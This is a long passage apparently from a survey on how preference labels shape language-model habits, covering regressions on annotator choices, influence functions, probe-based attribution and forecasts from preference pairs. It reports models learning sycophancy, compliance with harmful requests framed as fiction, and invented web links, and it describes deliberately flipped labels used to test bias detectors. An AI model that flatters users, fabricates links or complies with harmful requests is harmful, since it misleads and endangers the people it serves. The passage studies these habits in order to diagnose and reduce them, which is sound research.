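The descriptions need checking because GPT-5 writes them from only a few examples. A second model used each description to judge 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if those judgements correlated significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset passed. The mean correlation was only 0.33, so a description is a rough label for the pattern. Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before drawing conclusions from a description.

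The regression in the last step is

Pr(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count and α is a constant. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, the average difference in the predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature rather than B. Unlike Sharma and colleagues, they estimate one feature at a time. If two features often occur together, each can get credit for the other's effect.

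### What annotators could choose and what they chose

The first three steps don't use the labels. They reveal what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways the two answers differ, any of which an annotator could express a preference about. The regression then reveals expressed preferences, the differences that predict the annotators' actual choices.

For example, annotators' preferences would poorly explain why a model is markedly secular if the two answers in each pair never differed on religion. Before paying for any labels, a developer can also check which preferences can be measured from the pairs, and generate more varied answers if an important contrast is missing.

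A feature's absence from the list of 32 is weaker evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, pairs making up 0.7% of the data were enough to create a strong bias towards bold type. The rarest feature that Movva and colleagues describe for LMArena occurs in about 1% of pairs, so their method could easily miss such a small group.

### How much of the choice the features explain

To see how much the features miss, Movva and colleagues compared predictions based on them with those of a reward model fine-tuned on the same labels. They measured accuracy by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features scored 0.672 on average and the reward model 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

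Results on individual datasets varied widely around this average. The features captured 93% of the improvement on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The low figure for HH-RLHF is surprising because the 23 features of Sharma and colleagues predicted its labels almost as well as a reward model did. The two studies used different subsets and measures, but access to the prompt may also explain part of the difference. In Sharma and colleagues' study, GPT-4 was given the whole conversation when it judged truthfulness or relevance, whereas the sparse autoencoder worked from the answers alone. When Movva and colleagues added information about how each answer related to its prompt to a regression on embeddings, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

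A further check used explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the annotator's explanation matched any of the active features. It found at least one match in 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for an equal number of random inactive features. Matches were counted regardless of direction, so an explanation that praised a discussion of AI would match a feature about leaving AI out. The result therefore supports the choice of features more than the signs of their coefficients.

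### What seven datasets reward

The table gives one or two of the larger effects in each dataset, in percentage points of win rate after controlling for length. The last column shows how often the feature was active.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
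| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Complies with a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
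| Tülu 3 (labels from GPT) | Refers to itself as an AI | −20 | 10% |

Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found models correctly refusing toxic requests while the other answer supplied the content. Voters usually chose the unsafe answer. Because these refusals were correct, impatience with overcautious models does not explain the votes against them. A developer would not want such labels, and the researchers could identify the pairs responsible and later relabelled them.

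The 19-point advantage of formatting on LMArena seems to conflict with the tiny Markdown coefficients from style control. Those coefficients imply that an answer one unit ahead on lists, headers and bold type together would win only about 52% of votes against an equally strong model. One likely reason is that style control separates out each model's strength, whereas the figure from Movva and colleagues may include some of it. They also used different votes and left out questions with objectively correct answers, so the results are not directly comparable.

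Preference labels can also weaken an explanation of a model's habit. Early ChatGPT might have reminded users that it was a language model because annotators valued candour. In PRISM, however, answers without such a reminder won 8 points more often. PRISM's annotators judged later models and may have grown tired of the reminders, so their choices are weak evidence of what OpenAI's annotators preferred in 2022. But they do make it less plausible that people generally like these reminders.

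The researchers compared datasets directly by having a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Some features that helped an answer in one dataset hurt it in another. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Voters on LMArena strongly favoured an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of informality. Developers often train on mixtures of such datasets, where opposite preferences may cancel out, so a model without a particular habit could still have learned from two groups of annotators with strong, conflicting tastes.

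Annotators within one dataset also disagree. In Community Alignment, the preference for lists over paragraphs was one of the largest effects, but it also varied the most between annotators. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the dataset's annotators preferred paragraphs.

### Principles written in words

An earlier method asks a language model for explanations directly, without using embeddings. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses a technique in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles, or constitution. The method starts from the judgements and looks for principles that would reproduce them.

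A language model reads individual pairs with their labels and suggests rules such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs, choosing an answer or marking the rule irrelevant. The program keeps the rules that best match the annotators' choices.

Language models already tend to choose what people choose, so a model's agreement with ordinary labels is weak evidence that the rules in an extracted constitution are informative. Reversing all the labels is a better test. On one dataset, a judge model agreed with the reversed labels 34% of the time by default and 61% of the time with an extracted constitution, so the rules contained information about the labels.

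Findeis and colleagues also searched for biases in about 13,000 human choices. A rule to pick the overly long answer matched 57% of the choices on Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. A rule to favour neutrality over information matched 58% in PRISM but only 41% on Chatbot Arena, so the direction of the preference again reversed between datasets. The method tests each rule separately and doesn't control for length, so the 62% match for numbered lists on Chatbot Arena probably partly reflects the preference for long answers. Several constitutions may also explain the same labels equally well.

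Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features per dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, missed voters' preference for unsafe answers and the effect of sustainability, and tended to find broader rules, such as answering directly and with specifics. But it did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, and when they put both sets of features into one regression, each set added predictive information the other lacked.

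Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, extended the older method so that the same traits can describe both a set of labels and a model. For each pair, a language model picks the answer that shows more of a trait. The researchers compare those picks with the annotators' choices:

strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × share of pairs where the trait applies

If a trait applies to 80% of pairs and annotators choose the answer with more of it in 60% of those, its strength is (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.8 = 0.16. On Chatbot Arena, verbosity also had a strength of 0.16, compared with 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.11 for factual correctness and 0.10 for a confident tone.

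The most informative results come from MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same 10,000 pairs:

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22–0.23 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10–0.11 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.17 |

Everyone saw the same answers, so the differences between columns must come from the judges rather than from a response artefact. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and the language model rely more on simple cues than experts do. Experts might also agree less with one another, which would lower all their scores. Even the experts favoured longer answers, so hiring them would probably have reduced a bias towards length without removing it.

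The researchers also applied the measure to two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, treating one version's answers as the annotators' choices. The version Meta entered on Chatbot Arena scored 0.97 for verbosity and 0.96 for bold and italic text relative to the public release. The site's voters also reward verbosity, though far less strongly. One would expect this if Meta had tuned the model to win votes, but a match between a model and a set of labels can't show that the labels shaped the model.

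### Did annotators dislike sustainability?

The coefficient of −34 points for sustainability in Community Alignment could easily be misread as hostility to environmental concerns, but 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

The pairs suggest a different explanation. In one, a user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommends renting or buying second-hand for environmental reasons. In another, a user wants help building a first website, and the losing answer starts with the environmental impact of web hosting. Movva and colleagues conclude that annotators mostly rejected these answers because sustainability had little to do with the question. The dataset's answers were deliberately diverse, and the model that wrote them probably included some values where they weren't relevant to the prompt.

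Annotators may have objected to more than irrelevance. In a third example, the user asks what is driving the growth of remote work, and the losing answer mentions lower emissions from commuting, which is at least a reasonable reply. The researchers also found that the effect of sustainability varied significantly with annotators' politics and country. It would probably have varied less if annotators had objected only to irrelevance.

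A direct test would be to mark the prompts where sustainability is relevant and estimate its effect on those prompts separately, much as the Meta study separated valid from invalid claims. If the effect there disappeared or turned positive, irrelevance would be the better explanation. Movva and colleagues did not report such a test, and their features alone aren't enough for one because they leave out the prompt.

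### Why a model can learn the feature anyway

The reward model relies on whatever predicts the winner, so the annotators' reasons affect it less. If off-topic answers lose and many of them mention sustainability, the reward model can do well by penalising irrelevance, mentions of sustainability, or both. Penalising irrelevance fits the labels better only if the data also contain enough pairs in which sustainability is relevant and the answer that discusses it wins. Without such pairs, the reward model might mark down a good answer to someone who asks how to cut household emissions. Movva and colleagues raise this as a risk but did not train a model to test it.

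They see a similar danger in HH-RLHF, whose annotators tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification. The annotators may have wanted help where it was possible, but a model could learn to avoid admitting any doubt. Similarly, in a dataset where most users' claims are valid, annotators can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree with users in general.

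A correlation in the labels is a useful warning about what a model might learn, even when it is poor evidence of what annotators wanted, as with jargon in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues. To find out what annotators respond to, researchers have to vary the feature themselves. This is why LMSYS planned to follow its regression with randomised trials of length and Markdown.

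## Tracing a behaviour to individual comparisons

A developer can learn from a regression that annotators favoured longer answers, but thousands of pairs may contribute to one coefficient. To check or repair the labels, the developer has to find the comparisons that produced the unwanted behaviour. Data attribution methods do this by scoring every training example on how much it contributed to a given behaviour of the trained model.

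The most direct way to measure how one pair affects a model would be to delete the pair, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for every pair in a dataset of 378,000 would take 378,000 training runs, so researchers estimate the effect instead.

### The effect of one pair

Influence functions, which come from the statistics of the 1970s, need only one trained model. The researcher chooses a test set of pairs with trusted labels, then estimates how the model's loss on that set would change if one training pair counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this formula to reward models:

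influence of pair d = −g_test · H⁻¹ · g_d

Here g_d is the gradient of the loss on pair d, which lists how fast that loss rises as each model parameter increases, and g_test is the same gradient for the test set. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained model. Its inverse converts g_d into an estimate of how far the parameters would move if pair d were given more weight. If the influence is positive, that extra weight would raise the test loss, so the pair is harmful as measured by the test set.

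Suppose a reward model has a single parameter w, the number of points it adds for being the longer answer. Annotators chose the longer answer in 600 of 1,000 pairs, so training sets w to log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. The gradient is −0.4 for a pair that the longer answer won and 0.6 for a pair that the shorter answer won, and H is 0.24. If the test set contains only pairs in which the shorter answer should win, its gradient is also 0.6, and the influences are:

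- longer answer won: −0.6 × (−0.4) / 0.24 = +1.0
- shorter answer won: −0.6 × 0.6 / 0.24 = −1.5

Pairs that the longer answer won are therefore harmful. Deleting one of the 1,000 would lower the average test loss by about 0.001.

If the researcher instead uses a test set in which the longer answer should always win, its gradient is −0.4 and the two influences become −0.67 and +1.0. The training data and the reward model are the same, but the harmful pairs are now the ones that the shorter answer won. Influence functions find the pairs that pull the model away from whatever standard the researcher put into the test set, so they can't establish which labels are biased.

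This makes it risky to take the test set from the same annotators as the training data. If they all like long answers, the test labels will favour length too, and the pairs that teach the bias will look helpful. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes measuring each example's influence on its own loss, which doesn't require a test set. Wrong labels tend to score highly because the model has to make a specific adjustment to fit a label that the other examples contradict. This should work best for stray mistakes, because when most annotators share a bias, the other examples support the biased label.

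### Cheaper approximations

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. Min and colleagues fine-tuned only a small set of weights added to Llama-3-8B, but there were still 42 million of them, so the Hessian would have almost two quadrillion entries. They used an approximation called DataInf, which needs only products between gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes in a way that roughly preserves those products. For 100,000 preference pairs, compression cut storage from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes and running time from about 29 hours to 11. DataInf detected biased labels about as well with compression as without it.

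A cruder approximation drops the Hessian and asks only whether two gradients point in similar directions. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used this to select SFT examples that teach a particular skill. They briefly trained a model on a random 5% of the data, saved a checkpoint after each pass, and scored every example by

Σ over checkpoints of (learning rate × cosine similarity between the test gradient and the example's update)

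Training on the top-scoring 5% often worked better than training on the whole dataset. Xia and colleagues chose cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the gradients, because short answers tend to have larger gradients. A dot product would have favoured short examples whatever they contained, so someone who used it to search for length bias in the data could end up measuring a length bias in the method.

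Dropping the Hessian may matter more when the aim is to find bad examples. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, compared influence functions with gradient similarity, which leaves the Hessian out, on about 8,500 human choices between short summaries. Gradient similarity was better at finding the most helpful pairs. When they deleted the 30% it ranked highest, the retrained reward model did no better than chance. But it was only about as good as random selection at finding harmful pairs. Deleting the 10% that influence functions ranked worst raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. The 100 test pairs came from the same dataset, so the search could find noisy labels but was poorly suited to finding a taste that the annotators shared.

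### Finding labels that researchers had flipped

Min and colleagues added biased labels to HH-RLHF to test whether influence functions could find them. For length bias, they made the longer answer the winner in a random fifth of 15,000 pairs. The longer answer had already won most of these, so this reversed only 6.56% of the 15,000 labels. For sycophancy, they reversed 4.17% of the labels in another 15,000 pairs, making the winner the answer that two language models had rated more sycophantic. They then trained a reward model on each set.

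The two test sets reflected the opposite preferences, with 2,629 pairs in which annotators had preferred the shorter answer and 171 in which they had preferred the less sycophantic one. The table gives each detection method's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random flipped pair as more suspicious than a random unflipped one.

| Method | Length bias | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
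| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the reward model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance to nearest test pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the test set | 0.576 | 0.560 |

The second and third methods look for pairs on which the reward model is uncertain. The last two look for pairs whose internal representations differ from those of the test pairs. Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which answer in each pair was more helpful, and treated disagreement with the label as a sign of bias. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions caught 5.3 percentage points more of the length flips than GPT-4o did and 14.8 points more of the sycophancy flips.

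Even with an AUC of 0.8, reviewers would still have a lot of checking to do. To catch 80% of the length flips, Min and colleagues' detector would also flag about a third of the unflipped pairs. Since flipped pairs are rare, only about one in seven flagged pairs would actually be flipped. For sycophancy flips, the figure would be about one in 16. Some of the other flagged pairs may also have bad labels, because the original annotators had biases.

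The choice of test set mattered as much as the invented example suggests. When Min and colleagues used pairs in which annotators had preferred the longer answer, the AUC for length bias fell to 0.202. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the good one, so the detector was probably responding much more to length than to quality. A test set from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, gave only 0.620, even though its winning answers were also shorter. The size of the test set mattered less, and about 50 pairs were enough.

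They also ran the method on the original labels. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the labels. For length, the judges disagreed with the original label on 47 of the suspicious pairs and 13 of the random ones. For sycophancy, they disagreed on 55 and 33. This is the best evidence that the method finds questionable human labels, although the judges could see which answer was longer, and the two co-authors knew what the study was about. Many of the 55 sycophancy disagreements were probably ordinary differences of opinion, since the judges also disagreed with the label on 33 of the random pairs.

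Correcting the labels had mixed results. When the researchers reversed the most suspicious 6.56% of labels in the length experiment and retrained, accuracy rose from 50% to 59% on pairs with a shorter winner but fell from 45% to 41% on pairs with a longer one. On the two groups combined, accuracy was still about 49%, no better than guessing, and a reward model trained on the original labels did no better. The corrections had changed which length the model preferred without making it a good judge of answers. The sycophancy experiment went better. After the researchers reversed 6.26% of the labels, combined accuracy rose from 64% to 70%, though on only 321 pairs. (Min and colleagues also used influence scores to guide a simulated annotator towards an expert's priorities.)

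### A behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers often test attribution methods on planted examples because, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out, nobody knows the true causes in a real dataset. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri instead studied a behaviour that had arisen by accident, and checked their ranking of the training data by retraining the model.

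The behaviour appeared in OLMo 2 7B during DPO. The SFT checkpoint refused certain harmful requests, while the DPO checkpoint complied if the request came with an instruction about form, such as a word limit. Without that instruction, both checkpoints refused. Xiao and Aranguri measured the change on 120 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with 100 answers to each, and had GPT-5-mini score the answers for harm. The effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

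Their method compares activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a text. They pass every answer through the SFT checkpoint and average its activations into one vector, a(answer). They then calculate

behaviour vector = average of [a(DPO model's answer) − a(SFT model's answer)]

pair vector = a(chosen answer) − a(rejected answer)

score of a pair = cosine similarity between the two vectors

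The average in the first line covers 150 prompts on which the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the chosen answer differs from the rejected one in the same way that the DPO model's answers differ from the SFT model's.

To check that the behaviour vector had captured the intended behaviour, the researchers added it to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied with many more harmful requests that included an instruction about form, but hardly any more of those without one.

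The top-ranked pairs were easy to interpret. They had harmful or explicit prompts, often with detailed instructions on tone and form. In each of the top five, the chosen answer complied while the rejected one refused. In the bottom five it was the other way round. The highest score was 0.59 and the lowest −0.63.

### How the probe relates to influence functions

The score says nothing directly about what training on a pair would do. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, worked out how scores of this kind relate to influence functions:

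1. Replace the loss on the test set with the strength of a chosen direction v in the model's activations, such as a direction associated with sycophancy.
2. Drop the Hessian, as in gradient similarity.
3. Ignore how the model's parameters connect the activations on different texts. What remains is the product of v and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations.
4. Approximate that gradient by the difference between the activations on the training answer and those on the answer the model would have given itself.

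Their derivation is for SFT, where each prompt has one training answer. For preference pairs, Xiao and Aranguri subtract the rejected answer instead of the model's own.

An influence function that uses one example answer as its target tends to find training examples with similar wording or incidental topics. For example, Kowal and colleagues looked for the source of a malicious answer that also touched on legal matters. Ordinary influence functions found training examples about legal terms and tax relief. When they used a direction for malice as the target instead, the most influential examples concerned oppression and crime.

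The later steps make the method faster but less reliable. Scoring 1,000 examples took about 20 minutes with influence functions, just over two minutes with the score in step 4, and under one minute with a version that also omits the model's own answer. The fast methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions. When the harmful examples were maths solutions with mistakes and the test was for malice, the fastest method sometimes failed completely.

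### What changed after retraining

Xiao and Aranguri deleted the 30,000 top-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. The rate of harmful answers fell by 63%, more than when they ranked the pairs with a version of LESS or with GPT-5-mini's ratings of harm. Once they had built the probe, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for GPT-5-mini. Both alternatives did better than the probe at the smallest number of deletions they tried, so the probe's advantage was in finding a large group of pairs that contributed to the harmful answers.

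The 63% drop is good evidence that these pairs helped to cause the behaviour. It doesn't show what was wrong with them, because deleting a pair removes its prompt, its two answers and its label at once.

Swapping the labels is a more specific test because it keeps the same prompts and answers. When Xiao and Aranguri swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the same 30,000 pairs, harmful answers fell by 78% and mathematical ability fell slightly. They take this as a sign that many of the pairs were mislabelled. But a swap also turns a pair that rewarded compliance into one that rewards refusal, which would reduce compliance even if the original label had been reasonable.

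The pairs are better evidence of label bias. The developers had GPT-4o score several answers to each prompt against a rubric. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. In the top-ranked pairs, GPT-4o had given the highest score to an answer that complied with a request another model had refused. The cause could be GPT-4o's judgement or a rubric that gave too much credit for following instructions.

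Some labels also wrongly favoured refusals. In one of the five lowest-ranked pairs, the user wanted a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, and the chosen answer refused. GPT-4o therefore seems to have been inconsistent about refusals as well as too lenient. Whether a high-ranked label is a mistake depends on what the developer wanted. One of the top five prompts asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which some developers would allow.

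The largest reduction, 84%, came from deleting every pair that included an answer from any of four of the 20 models that wrote the answers. Xiao and Aranguri chose the four whose winning answers were most overrepresented among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. The result suggests a response artefact. If a few models complied with harmful requests more often and also wrote better answers in general, compliant answers would tend to win, and DPO could reward compliance even if compliance had no effect on GPT-4o's choices.

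Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give the mathematics of such artefacts. Suppose one model always writes the chosen answer and another always writes the rejected one, and they show a feature in shares p_c and p_r of their answers. Someone who looked only at that feature could identify the chosen answer with accuracy

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

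If the first model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 70% of the time, even if they have little to do with quality. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. With a larger pool of models, the gap averages out if the feature is unrelated to what the judge rewards, but remains if better models tend to have the feature. A gap can also persist within one kind of prompt even when it disappears over the whole dataset.

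OLMo 2's pool of 20 models should have removed many accidental patterns, but probably not this one. Answers that comply with a request also follow its instructions, so compliance is closely related to something GPT-4o was likely to reward. Removing four models can't separate a response artefact from label bias, because it deletes both their answers and the labels on them. A researcher could separate the two by keeping all the answers, having a stricter judge relabel only the pairs with harmful prompts, and retraining the model. If compliance hardly fell, the answers would be the more likely cause.

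The 84% is also hard to compare with the other figures. If the 20 models had contributed equally, removing four would delete more than a third of the dataset, whereas deleting 30,000 pairs removed 8%. The researchers also tried four ways of ranking the models, each of which picked a different set of four, and the 84% is for the most successful set.

No human annotator compared these answers, so the results apply to human feedback only by analogy. The calculation would be the same whoever chose the answers. But people probably disagree with one another more than a single judge model disagrees with itself, which could spread a bias thinly over many pairs and make its source harder to find. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias got a weak result from human comparisons, which is a reason for caution. Kowal and colleagues had more success with OpenAssistant conversations written by people, although they used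 them for SFT. Training on the 5% of conversations that their fastest method rated safest gave the same conversational ability as training on all of them, and reduced the harmfulness score from 2.3 to 0.8.

### Why did the opposing examples lose?

An attribution method will always rank some pair as the most influential, even for a behaviour with no particular source in the data. In Xiao and Aranguri's ranking, the pair most opposed to the behaviour had a slightly stronger score than the pair most in favour of it. The dataset contained examples that rewarded refusal and examples that rewarded compliance, and the ranking alone can't explain why the model learned to comply.

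Xiao and Aranguri found the same puzzle when they grouped random test prompts with the training pairs that matched them. In one group, the DPO model complied with harmful requests that the SFT model had refused, even though the matching pairs had rewarded refusal.

Retraining answers part of the objection. Deleting the top-ranked pairs reduced the behaviour far more than deleting 30,000 random ones, but the effects should have been about the same if the top of the ranking were arbitrary. Most outsiders can't run this test because it requires the training data and the checkpoint from just before DPO. According to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Goodfire considers fully open systems such as OLMo necessary for alignment and AI safety research.

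But retraining doesn't explain why compliance rose. Removing the pairs that most strongly favoured compliance would reduce it whatever the cause. Pairs that rewarded compliance may have outnumbered the others, or resembled the test prompts more closely. The model may also have learned from thousands of harmless pairs to carry out detailed instructions, and then applied this to harmful ones. A search for harmful pairs would miss that cause, which might account for some of the 37% of the behaviour that remained after filtering. Researchers could test this by running DPO on the harmless pairs alone and checking whether compliance still rose.

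Some habits may not come from a small group of training examples. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained a model on 25,000 examples from the SFT data for OLMo 3 and studied seven habits, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. To find the examples responsible for each habit, they ranked the data with probes, activation differences, influence functions and a language model judge. They then deleted the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. Even removing all the bold markers from the training answers didn't reduce the share of the model's answers that used bold.

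The methods had worked on planted data. When Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, the judge found 97% of the risky examples, and deleting the examples it ranked highest eliminated the harmful behaviour. But success with planted examples is weak evidence that a method can trace a habit that arises naturally.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had most of these habits from earlier training on text that included chatbot-style answers, and that almost any SFT data would bring them out. Training on coding problems alone produced many of them. Refusal was the clear exception, since it did not appear after training on code and filtering reduced it. Xiao and Aranguri also studied refusal, so their 63% may come from an unusually favourable case. The same kind of filtering failed against the sycophancy that OLMo 3 learned from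 neutral-looking pairs.

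## Predicting habits from the data before training

Data attribution starts from a habit that someone has already noticed in a trained model. It can rank the preference pairs by their influence on the habit without explaining why those that favour it outweighed those that oppose it. Predicting the habit from the pairs before training is a stricter test, because the prediction has to specify a direction and can therefore be wrong.

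*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) argues for this test on the grounds that if we understood how data produce habits, we could predict which habits a dataset would produce. The study comes from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors.

### From preference pairs to a forecast

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe a forecasting method that they developed at Goodfire. They tested it mainly on Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs that the Allen Institute built for OLMo 3. (Blank and colleagues traced OLMo 3's sycophancy to the same pairs.) They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT examples and ran the preference pairs through it before any preference training:

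1. A sparse autoencoder splits the model's activations into about 65,000 features. The researchers group features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters, each of which should correspond to a broader concept, such as religious texts.
2. They sort the pairs into 512 topics according to which clusters are active in either answer, ignoring which answer won.
3. For each pair, a feature counts +1 if it is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. The average over a cluster is the pair's score for that concept.
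4. They compare the average score within a topic with the average over all other pairs. A positive difference predicts that DPO will strengthen the concept in that topic.

Suppose a cluster has ten features related to web links. In one pair, four are active only in the chosen answer and one only in the rejected answer, which gives a score of 0.3. If the average score is 0.3 for requests for resources and 0.05 elsewhere, the difference is 0.25. Subtracting the average elsewhere is necessary because longer answers tend to activate more features of every kind, so if the chosen answers are usually longer, almost every cluster will have a positive score.

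With more than 400,000 combinations of topic and cluster, some will show large differences by chance. The researchers repeat the calculation on each half of the data and discard any combination whose difference changes sign. Noise would still pass this check half the time, so they rank the remaining combinations by the smaller of the two differences.

Another version of the method groups the pairs by features of the prompt. A count over the whole dataset might show that refusals are more common among chosen answers than rejected ones, which could be good or bad. Grouping by prompt can separate refusals of dangerous requests from refusals of harmless requests for advice.

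The method treats the reward as a sum of contributions from separate concepts. Under that assumption, the reweighting formula for RLHF becomes

log π(y | x) = log π_SFT(y | x) + (1/β) × Σ log c_i(x, y) + constant

where c_i measures how strongly answer y expresses concept i, and β is the penalty strength. If the concepts are independent, a researcher can forecast each one separately. Many are not. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning one kind of formatting, such as bold type, its use of other kinds usually fell too.

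### What the R² of 0.9 measures

To check the forecasts, the researchers had the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after DPO, then measured how much each cluster's activity had changed. The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes across clusters (R² = 0.9).

The R² does not mean that the method predicted 90% of the model's new habits. It was measured on prompts from the training data, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar ones. The forecast and the check also relied on the same autoencoder, so a habit for which it had no feature would be missing from both and wouldn't lower the R².

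Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues expected this because many of the groups contain only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. Goodfire's announcement of the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives the 0.9 but not the 0.58. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it has built the method into Silico, a platform it markets to model developers.

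### Habits forecast from Dolci

The method predicted that DPO on Dolci would weaken refusals, and it did. Averaged over several safety tests, the rate of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 15.7% to 21.7%. It rose from 9.0% to 14.3% in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo, but only from 12.0% to 13.2% in the 7-billion-parameter one. Many of the preference pairs responsible present a harmful request as fiction. In one, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI looking for a dealer in a world without ethics, and an answer that plays along is chosen over a refusal.

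The change was partly an improvement, because Llama also complied with more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (99% after DPO, compared with 89% before). DPO had apparently made it less likely to refuse requests of any kind.

Ai2 (2026), which created Dolci, gives the same account of the weaker refusals. A developer has little reason to exaggerate flaws in its own dataset, so its agreement makes the account somewhat more credible. But Ai2 describes Goodfire's experiments and does not report repeating them.

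The method also flagged requests for resources on sensitive topics, where chosen answers often included web addresses. Bhalla and colleagues asked 100 such questions and tested every link in the answers. Failed links rose from 37 before DPO to 412 after it. Some websites block automated checks, so a few may have been real, but the researchers also checked by hand and found that almost all the links were invented.

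Goodfire describes the habit of supplying links as learning "what helpfulness looks like to a rater", but no human rater chose these answers, since the developers had labelled nearly all the pairs by model size or with GPT-4.1. If larger models supply more links, the habit could be an artefact of their responses rather than a result of anyone's taste.

The third case is praise for users who ask about physics. In one training pair, a user complains that nobody will explain what a photon is. The chosen answer calls the concern "profoundly valid", while the rejected answer goes straight to a definition. To test the forecast, the researchers wrote physics questions full of meaningless equations and had GPT-5.5 rate the praise in each answer from 1 to 7. The average rose from 1.32 to 2.18, so the model flattered users more, but still not much.

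Llama's average score across 15 general sycophancy tests hardly changed, and Goodfire concludes that sycophancy grew only in specific contexts. But Blank and colleagues found that DPO on the same pairs made OLMo 3 much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The models and tests differ, and an average over 15 tests could hide a large change in one of them. Even so, the conflicting results suggest that searching the pairs for visible praise or agreement can miss another form of sycophancy.

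Bhalla and colleagues describe their published cases as some of the "most interesting and egregious", so these cases don't show how often a typical forecast succeeds. Two others were stranger: a greater ability to recognise which AI benchmark a description referred to, and a genre of fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. Ai2 points out that nobody would have thought to test for the fan fiction. Finding such habits may be the method's most practical use.

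The researchers also deleted pairs that seemed to teach a habit and repeated DPO:

| Habit in Llama 3.1 8B | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO without those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% |
| Links that failed, 100 prompts | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Naming the benchmark | 8% | 25% | 28% |
| Fan fiction score, 1 to 7 | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Praise on physics questions, 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | – |

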